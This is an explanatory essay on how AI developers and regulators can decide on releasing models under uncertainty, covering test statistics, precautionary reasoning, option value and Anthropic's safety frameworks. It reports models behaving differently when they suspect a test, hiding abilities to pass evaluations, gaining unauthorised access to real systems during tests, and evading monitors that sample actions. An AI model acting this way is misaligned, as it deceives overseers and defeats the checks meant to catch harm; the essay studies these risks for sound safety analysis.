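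If test results might not be independent, a long run of tests without a failure can be less reassuring than a shorter one. Salako and Zhao show that, in their first example, an assessor who gives any probability to positive correlation between results eventually becomes less confident in the software as clean tests accumulate. A long clean record may mean that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures. Software that fails on average once in 100,000 demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests, but tests unable to reveal failures would produce a clean record every time.

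If the software might have no faults at all, the worst-case confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior chance of fault-free software and a 10% chance of positive correlation, it levels off at about

0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%.

Salako and Zhao do not expect self-driving cars to be fault-free, and nobody should expect large language models to be. In some of their cases, a record with failures supports more confidence than one without any. This makes sense if failures show that the tests can detect them. A developer can get similar reassurance without waiting for real failures by planting known faults and checking whether the tests find them.

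Tests of AI agents raise another problem, because an agent in the real world may try a task many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four steps to be completed in order. They use results from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed ten attempts at every step. The evaluators had placed each model at the start of each step, so it never had to complete the earlier ones itself.

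How much one model's forty failures rule out depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task. If every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support that conclusion for up to 185 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10. When the chance *x* of completing each step is small, the chance of finishing within *b* attempts is roughly *b* × *x*⁴ in the first case and (*b* × *x*)⁴/24 in the second, which grows much faster with *b*.

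Both limits assume that the agent's chance of completing a step is never higher in the real world than in the test, whatever has happened before. A hidden common cause, such as a general way around the agent's restrictions, would break this assumption.

### Tests unlike real use

A clean test record on one kind of input sets no upper bound on the failure rate for another kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On two similarity measures, the suites' prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weak evidence against the suites, because they imitate attackers and most real queries are harmless. A fair comparison would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

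Models that recognise tests cause a worse problem, because even realistic prompts may not reveal how they behave elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. In the paper's hypothetical case, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer requires a rate of at most 10% in use. If the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher than in tests, it is 25%, and the model fails a requirement that it appeared to meet.

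Averaging more results cannot reveal whether a model behaves more safely in settings that look like tests than in other settings. A model that always behaves safely in test-like settings and never does elsewhere can have the same average score as one that behaves safely half the time everywhere. Evaluators have to compare results from the two kinds of setting.

Suspecting a test sometimes has only a modest measured effect on a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when its reasoning did not. The two other models with openly available weights showed the same pattern. But suspicion did not reliably make a model safer. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer and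 then carried out the dangerous instruction. The gap between 24% and 39% matters less than a tenfold error in the harm rate would.

Deliberate concealment would be much worse. If a fraction *h* of dangerous systems would pass every test by hiding what they can do, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below *h*, however many tests a system passes. In the release example, the upper probability of danger starts at 0.004. If one dangerous system in ten would hide, perfect results lower that probability to about 0.0004, just low enough for full release. If one in five would hide, they lower it only to about 0.0008, and the developer should choose limited release. More tests of the same kind would not change either decision, so the developer would learn more from research into whether models hide their abilities.

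### Carrying unresolved cases into the decision

When a test record doesn't show what would have happened in some cases, the developer can represent each of those cases as a range instead of guessing. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply this to changes to an AI agent's controls in *AGENT-RISK*. In their main experiment, an agent worked on coding tasks in an isolated environment while a second model scored the risk of each action. They had records of 7,200 runs in which the agent could take any action. They wanted to know how often the agent would cause harm if a new control refused its riskiest actions and let it try something else.

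The records give the outcome of every run in which the control would never have intervened. In the others, nobody knows what the agent would have done after a refusal. Counting these runs as harmless, unless harm had already occurred before the refusal, gives the lower bound on the harm rate, and counting them all as harmful gives the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues required a harm rate of at most 0.25 and a minimum success rate on the tasks.

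| Proposed control | Range from the records | Estimate after reruns | Rate in live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 | decline |
| Second | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 | approve |

Both ranges contain 0.25, so a developer could not make either decision from the records alone. A developer who looked only at the upper ends would have declined both controls, including one that turned out to be acceptable. One who treated each refusal as the end of the run would have estimated the first control's harm rate at 0.2445 and approved that control.

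The researchers had saved the state of the environment before each high-risk action, so they could rerun the open cases from the point of refusal. The reruns needed about half as many calls to the agent as live tests large enough to reach the same decisions, not counting the calls that produced the original records. The estimates were slightly low, and an error of that size would matter for a control closer to the limit. In another experiment, the upper bound that Zhao and colleagues could guarantee on the harm rate rose from 0.064 to 0.159 when the records did not show whether harm came before or after a control stopped the agent.

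The same approach suits harms that testers can observe many times, but it would be less useful for a catastrophe, because a few unresolved cases out of thousands are enough to raise the upper probability above 0.000444.

### From test results to an overall judgement

Developers often present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines seven parts of an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. If all seven must hold and doubts about them are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can be this confident in claims about future events. A complete safety case has many more parts, so the same calculation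 would require even higher confidence in each.

They also hold that the required confidence should rise with the harm a system could do. Raising confidence in the conclusion from 95% to 99.9% would mean cutting the doubt about each part from about 0.7% to 0.014%, a factor of fifty. The same increase takes only 2.3 times as many clean trials when independence is certain. Extra confidence is therefore easy to gain only to the extent that it depends on the number of trials. Most of the remaining doubt is about things like whether the prompts were realistic or the model recognised the test, and repeating the test does little to reduce it. A second argument that relies on different assumptions could help more. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%.

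A safety case also has to connect what a model can do with the harm that would follow. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise thresholds that rely only on ability benchmarks and propose *Bayesian networks* instead. A Bayesian network divides a risk into variables and specifies how the probability of each depends on the variables that directly affect it, so evidence about one variable changes the estimates for the others. In their case study of phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information), the factors include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them and how well defences detect them.

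For a much smaller illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can run phishing campaigns by itself. A serious breach has a probability of 0.2 if it can and 0.05 if it cannot. The overall probability is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095.

If new tests lower the probability that the model can help attackers from 30% to 10%, the overall probability of a breach falls only to 6.5%, because attackers can cause breaches without the model. Even proof that the model lacked this ability would leave a 5% chance of a breach. In this case, the network shows that better evidence about the defences would make the most difference.

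Entering a single number for each variable can make the result look more certain than it is. If the evidence only narrows the chance that the model has the ability to between 10% and 50%, the probability of a breach ranges from 6.5% to 12.5%, and the developer again needs a rule for making decisions based on a range of probabilities.

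## When withholding is also risky, and the value of waiting

Delaying a release can do harm, though the example has so far treated withholding as harmless. Patients may die of diseases that the system would have helped cure, and attackers may exploit security holes that it would have found. A less careful developer may also release a similar system first.

Suppose withholding has a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 of causing a loss of 1,000, which either kind of release would prevent. Suppose also that the developer uses the widest earlier range for the probability of danger, 0.00005 to 0.01.

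| Option | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −90.10 | 9.50 |
| Limited release | −4.06 | 5.95 |
| Withhold | −10 | −1 |

Under Γ-maximin, the preferred choice at this level of confidence was withholding when withholding was worth 0, but it is now limited release. A developer that demands more confidence has to consider a wider range for every risk, including the risks of withholding. Demanding more confidence therefore leads to withholding only if withholding has the better worst case, which here requires the upper probability of danger to be above about 0.016.

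The result also depends on how much of the loss a release would prevent. If a rival will release its system whatever the developer does, the loss occurs under every option, so it is no reason to prefer any of them. Γ-maximin favours limited release only if it prevents at least about 41% of the risk from withholding. A developer who argues that someone worse will otherwise release first should therefore explain how its own release would stop them.

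Releasing and withholding sometimes carry the same risk. Suppose a rival's system has the same flaw, and if the developer withholds, the rival's release will do as much harm as the developer's limited release would. The possible loss is then the same either way, and limited release is always better because it brings some benefit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this effect in a model of competing AI developers. If a catastrophe would harm all of them equally, that harm cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. Two developers who reason this way may both release a system that each would rather nobody released.

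### The precautionary principle

Environmental regulators often have to act before scientists know how dangerous something is. Many laws and treaties call for them to follow the *precautionary principle*, but versions of it differ greatly. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

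*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four versions of the principle that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. The last column applies them to the release decision.

| Version | What it requires | Possible result for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | A regulator may restrict the system without proof of danger |
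| Margin of safety | Activity stays below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | The developer admits fewer users than the tests suggest would be safe |
| Best available technology | The proponent uses the best safeguards or shows that there is no appreciable risk | Limited release under the strongest available controls |
| Prohibitory | The proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk or does not go ahead | Withhold |

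Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. They are truisms, but they are useful for answering people who demand proof of harm before doing anything. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls.

Sunstein understands a strong version of the precautionary principle to call for regulating anything that might endanger people or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that regulation and inaction create such risks too, so the principle forbids every option. In the extended example, it forbids full release because that could lose 10,000, and it forbids limited release and withholding because each could lose 1,000.

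Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. One reason is *loss aversion*, the tendency to dislike a loss much more than a missed gain of the same size. This is a danger in decisions about AI because the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack know they have lost something, while a patient who dies because a delay kept a drug from being discovered never learns of the loss.

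### Making precautions consistent

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, finds most attempts to defend the principle against Sunstein's objection inadequate. One is to ignore any risk whose evidence falls below a fixed standard, but this doesn't help when the danger and the harm from the precaution both meet the standard. Another is to say that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel answers that a regulator may also cause harm by imposing a restriction. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it may work better for a developer, who acts by releasing a system and only fails to help by withholding it.

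The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would restrict the precautionary principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent catastrophe, and every alternative might be catastrophic. Steel replies that many decision rules lead to the same choice in such easy cases, so these cases offer little guidance for harder ones.

Steel's own version has three adjustable parts: the kind of harm, the amount of evidence and the precaution to take. The precaution must be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. It is *consistent* if the rule that justifies it does not also give grounds for rejecting it, and *efficient* if it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions.

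A rule against any option that could plausibly lose 1,000 or more fails the consistency test, because it rules out all three options. If the rule applies only to losses above 5,000, it rules out full release but allows limited release and withholding. Of the two, limited release is more efficient because it gives up less of the benefit if the system is safe.

This answers Sunstein's objection, but the decision now depends on how large a loss counts as a catastrophe. A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel leaves this unclear. The reviewer also thinks Steel's approach counts harms two or three times, because it calls for caution both in the science and in the rules that regulators apply to it. This could happen with AI if an evaluator counted every borderline answer as harmful and a regulator then considered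 only the top of the resulting range.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that a precautionary rule faces problems if it allows any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. Suppose the rule ignores differences of less than 0.0001 in the probability of catastrophe. A developer can expand access in four steps, each bringing some benefit and raising the probability by 0.00005. The rule ranks each step above the one before it, yet it also ranks no expansion above all four steps, which together add 0.0002, so its ranking is circular. A rule that instead ignores all risks below some threshold avoids this circularity, but a regulator using it would have to assess all policies together, for much the same reason that a developer cannot safely judge small rollouts one at a time. Stefánsson allows that defenders of the principle could reject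 the conditions behind these proofs.

### Waiting to learn

Delay can also provide evidence, which makes it valuable even to someone who has a single precise probability and no aversion to risk or ambiguity. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974. Henry (1974) also showed it in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

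Suppose the probability of danger is exactly 0.0004 and full release is irreversible. The benefits or harms would build up evenly over ten years, and by the end of the first year researchers will know whether the system is dangerous. Withholding is harmless again. Full release now is worth 5.996, as before. A developer who waits gives up a tenth of the benefit but releases the system only if it is safe, which is worth

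0.9996 × 9 + 0.0004 × 0 = 8.996.

Waiting is therefore better by about 3. If researchers were going to learn nothing, full release after a year would be worth only

0.9996 × 9 − 0.0004 × 9,000 = 5.396,

and the developer should release the system now. The difference between 8.996 and 5.396 is the *option value* of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as

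E[max U] − max E[U].

The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best option after learning the truth, and the second is the expected utility of the best choice without that knowledge. Option value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

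A positive option value does not always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that taking an irreversible step immediately can still be best. Delay can be irreversible too, since the people who die during it cannot be brought back. In the example, the developer should release the system now if waiting would give up more than about 40% of the benefit. The advantage of waiting also disappears if the year's delay has more than a 0.003 chance of losing 1,000. That probability falls within the earlier range of 0.001 to 0.01, so a developer who has only that range would again need a rule for imprecise probabilities.

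If the research never mistakes a safe system for a dangerous one, waiting is worthwhile as long as the research would identify more than about a sixth of dangerous systems. But a delay spent repeating tests that a dangerous system can pass may not identify even that many.

Waiting also provides little information if people can learn about the danger only by using the system. Fisher and Hanemann contrast biologists, who can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down, with oil companies, which may have to drill to find out whether a site contains oil. If only use provides the information, the case for some release becomes stronger. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model can write malware, but they may need real users to learn how often safeguards fail. How widely they should release the system depends on how quickly additional users stop revealing much that is new.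 A small trial is enough if a thousand users would reveal nearly as much as a billion.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it hosts on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies once it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The table compares four plans under the same assumptions as before. In the table, a dangerous hosted system does a tenth of its possible harm before the developer withdraws it after a year.

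| Plan | If safe | If dangerous | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −10,000 | 5.996 |
| Host the model for everyone now | 10 | −1,000 | 9.596 |
| Host it for selected users for a year, then for everyone if safe | 9.6 | −100 | 9.556 |
| Wait a year, then release if safe | 9 | 0 | 8.996 |

Waiting is better than publishing the weights now but worse than either way of hosting the model. A developer that wants to eventually publish the weights can therefore host the model first.

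These figures assume that the harm comes slowly. If more than a quarter of it would come in the first year, waiting is better than hosting the model for everyone. Starting with selected users is better than waiting even if a dangerous system would do the full 1,000 of harm before the developer could withdraw it. Hosting also loses much of its advantage if someone steals the weights.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A pilot project costs less than full adoption, and the company learns something from it that it would not learn by waiting. But a pilot preserves a real option only if the possible loss is limited and the company can still make a meaningful decision afterwards. A limited release fails the second condition if the developer would never withdraw the model once customers depended on it.

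In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose an *adaptive speed limit* for a regulator that wants to control the pace of release but may know less than the developer. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge, forbids the developer to go faster, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. The developer may go slower. In their model, the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and may care less about harm or gain more from success, so if it chooses to hold back, the regulator has no reason to want it to go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across everything the developer might know and all such preferences. But the regulator still needs a single prior probability that the technology is dangerous in order to set the limit, so this guarantee does not cover ambiguity about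 the danger itself.

### Choosing when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom applies the same trade-off to superintelligence, measuring each plan by how long people now alive can expect to live. In the simplest version, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and raise the average to 1,400 years, while a failed launch would kill everyone. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%.

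Society could also launch later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before launch, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the risk of a failed launch falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is when it reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if it is already lower. The table applies this formula to four rates of progress.

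| Fall in risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

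Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of his fuller models, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment. In one model, researchers test the system each time they reduce its risk by another fifth. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which on average does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

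In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for favouring acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Even as a theory, though, its way of valuing lives has troubling results. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Under the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be justified, because the survivors' 1,400 years would raise the average across everyone from 40 years to 56.

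The models also leave out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if we count them, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. However, humanity might die out from another cause while it waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the two dangers and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which suggests that developers may want to launch earlier than is best for everyone else.

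### How long a leader can wait

All these calculations assume that someone knows how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this. The scenario uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The regulator wants to limit the risk in any month, but also to delay development by no more than 12 months so that a rival does not overtake.

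The most advanced model would be about 57 times too risky without further safety research. At the estimated productivity, closing this gap would take a developer at least 17.2 of its 30 months, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both guarantees. Like Γ-maximin, Gan's guarantees depend on the worst value that the regulator cannot rule out.

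A developer can keep both promises by working only on safety at first and then following the original development path. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a developer that starts that path a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for development instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

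The 12-month limit is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leading developer could pause alone for about a year before a follower overtook it, but this is weak confirmation because its model already includes a 12-month catch-up time as a setting. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead of its competitors. A pause that uses up this lead ends when a rival catches up, so it is less likely than a government ban to become permanent. If Bostrom is right about when safety research is most productive, the developer should save those months until the system exists and researchers can test it.

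## How AI developers decide when they cannot rule out a danger

Several AI developers have written policies, usually called *safety frameworks*, for deciding when a model is too dangerous to use or release without extra protection. A framework typically names dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The companies do not present these policies as applications of decision theory, so the comparisons below with Γ-maximin and other rules are interpretations of what they did.

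### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had crossed a threshold: the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still evaluating it at the time of release and applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution. These included software that blocks dangerous information about biological weapons, rewards for people who find ways around that software, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, whose results did not come near the threshold,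 kept the weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on safety. The company had to use the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold, but also if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. If *u* is the upper probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and *c* is the largest chance that the developer is willing to disregard, the policy amounts to

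use the stronger safeguards unless *u* < *c*.

This condition does not use the best estimate. The value of *c* must be above 0 because no amount of testing can prove that an ability is absent, but the phrase "sufficiently far below" does not specify the value. The policy gives developers a good reason to test, since a developer that knows little about its model has to protect it more heavily. If safeguards were required only after someone had proved the danger, a developer could avoid them by not testing.

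Anthropic's uncertainty led to safeguards rather than a ban, just as Γ-maximin led to limited release in the main example. But this is weak evidence that Anthropic was following a cautious rule, because the safeguards had small drawbacks. The company expected them to need only moderate extra computing power and to block a few legitimate requests. Suppose safeguards reduce utility by 1 and prevent a loss of 1,000 if the model has the ability. Someone who maximises expected utility will also use them if the probability of the ability is above 0.001.

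Expected-utility maximisation and Γ-maximin can recommend different choices when a precaution is expensive. Suppose a precaution costs 100 and prevents a harm that would cause a loss of 1,000. The best estimate of the harm's probability is 0.05, and the upper probability is 0.3. At the best estimate, the expected loss is 50 without the precaution and 100 with it, so an expected-utility maximiser doesn't take the precaution. At the upper probability, the expected loss without it is 300, so someone who follows Γ-maximin takes the precaution.

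Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also had to rule out that the model needed an even stricter level of safeguards, and it did. Under this kind of policy, a developer that cannot rule this out and has not yet built the stricter safeguards must withhold the model.

### A threshold that became harder to rule out

The next difficult threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

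If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model that pursues harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. As with Opus 4, it took a fairly easy precaution without having established that it needed to.

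Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Version 3 dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. It also dropped the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund report two of Anthropic's reasons. The first is that less responsible developers might take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. The second is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. In the notation above, a developer under that pressure can raise *c* without saying so or changing its written policy.

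Under version 3, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards, commits to some further steps whatever its competitors do, and recommends the most demanding measures for the whole industry. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund disliked this version at first but came to prefer an honest account of the company's constraints to promises it would not keep. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

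### Risk compared with what competitors do

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assesses each danger in two ways. *Marginal risk* is the risk the company's systems add to that from other developers' systems. *Absolute risk* is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

For a single decision, expected utility supports using the marginal figure, but that figure can be misleading when every developer relies on it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 41%, but each adds only

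0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6%.

If four of the five developers become more reckless and each one's chance rises to 30%, the total rises to about 78%. The fifth developer now adds only 2.4 percentage points, although its own behavior hasn't changed. A developer's marginal risk can therefore look smaller as the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous.

Reporting absolute risk as well makes this visible, but a company can publish a worrying absolute figure and still base its decision on the marginal one. Under version 3, if marginal risk is part of Anthropic's reason for going ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Williams and Freund warn that an exception based on competitors' behaviour, like the one in the old policy, also tempts a company to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot.

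### Evidence for a rating of "very low"

The February report states its conclusions in words, rating the risk from automated research as "very low". It rates the risks from sabotage by AI models and from help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from help with novel chemical or biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty.

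METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the part on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

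METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone. The later evidence is a good reason to believe the rating now, but it cannot justify the decision to release the model, which Anthropic had to make without it.

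### How Anthropic divides up the risk of misalignment

Anthropic's later assessments explain more of the reasoning behind the ratings. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) considered whether a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, might take harmful actions of its own accord. It separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt such an action and how likely the attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security.

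The company's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more detailed structure. It distinguishes *known* misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think its models have, from two unknown kinds that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of situations. *Context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, the risk is

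probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

and the total is the sum of the three. The table gives Anthropic's main conclusions.

| Kind of misalignment | How serious or likely it is | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | expected harm is low | likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | very unlikely to exist | somewhat likely |
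| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | expected harm is low | likely |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that this formula is true by definition. The hard part is estimating its factors, and many of the estimates assume that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other conclusions would fail if this assumption were wrong.

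A shared assumption makes it misleading to estimate each factor separately and multiply. Suppose the assumption has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, severe pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing, and safeguards would miss it 30% of the time. If it is wrong, the figures are 10% and 90%. The probability that such misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is then

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0117.

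More than three quarters of this figure comes from the case where the assumption is wrong. Averaging each factor before multiplying would give 0.019 × 0.36, or about 0.0068, little more than half the correct figure. Mowshowitz makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it, so its safeguards have probably not prevented the harm either.

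Anthropic's case for its safeguards depends largely on the expectation that a model would have to take many steps to do catastrophic harm and that the company would catch at least one of them. One of its several monitors, as Mowshowitz describes it, checks a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by the most common kinds of coding agent. If the monitor picks actions at random and flags every harmful one it checks, a model that takes ten harmful actions has a 94% chance of triggering an alarm. A second stage then filters out false alarms, but in two tests it also discarded most of the true ones. If it discards half of the true alarms at random, the chance of catching the model falls to 74%, or to 12.5% if the model needs only one harmful action. A model with information about which actions the monitors skip might never trigger an alarm.

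Recent incidents give reason to doubt that developers will notice when a model does something dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic found the break-ins only when a similar incident at OpenAI led it to review its records.

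### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" because it had become more uncertain, though it judged that its arguments would probably still support "very low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

More uncertainty in both directions is a good reason to change a rating of "very low" if the rating describes the top of a range of probabilities, but not if it describes the middle. The August change therefore looks like a move towards judging by the upper probability, though someone with a single probability could have made the same change, because a very small probability can be too low by much more than it can be too high. For instance, a developer that was sure of a probability of 0.0001 and now thinks it equally likely to be 0.00001 or 0.001 should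 raise its estimate to about 0.0005. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had reported its uncertainty about novel weapons separately from the rating. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means the same thing in both cases.

The earlier ratings had stayed at "very low" even as the assessed risk rose. In a pilot report in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". The April update on Mythos Preview rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models". On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that had mistakenly called the alignment risk "low" instead of "very low". Seven weeks later, the company officially rated the misalignment risk "low".

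Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company did this after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its screening software that it had not noticed earlier. The change shows that in February the company was mistaken about its own safeguards, which are among the things a developer should know best. It is not evidence that anyone had exploited the gap.

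Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of automated research than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In a new test, models look for the root causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is unusually specific for a safety framework, and outsiders can at least see the gap between the two scores.

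In November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast lets a company prepare before the evidence is conclusive. Doing so was also easier under version 3, because meeting the threshold now commits the company to pursue the relevant goals of its safety plan and no longer exposes it to a possible pause. The company therefore has much less incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, but the announcement also provides less protection than it once would have.

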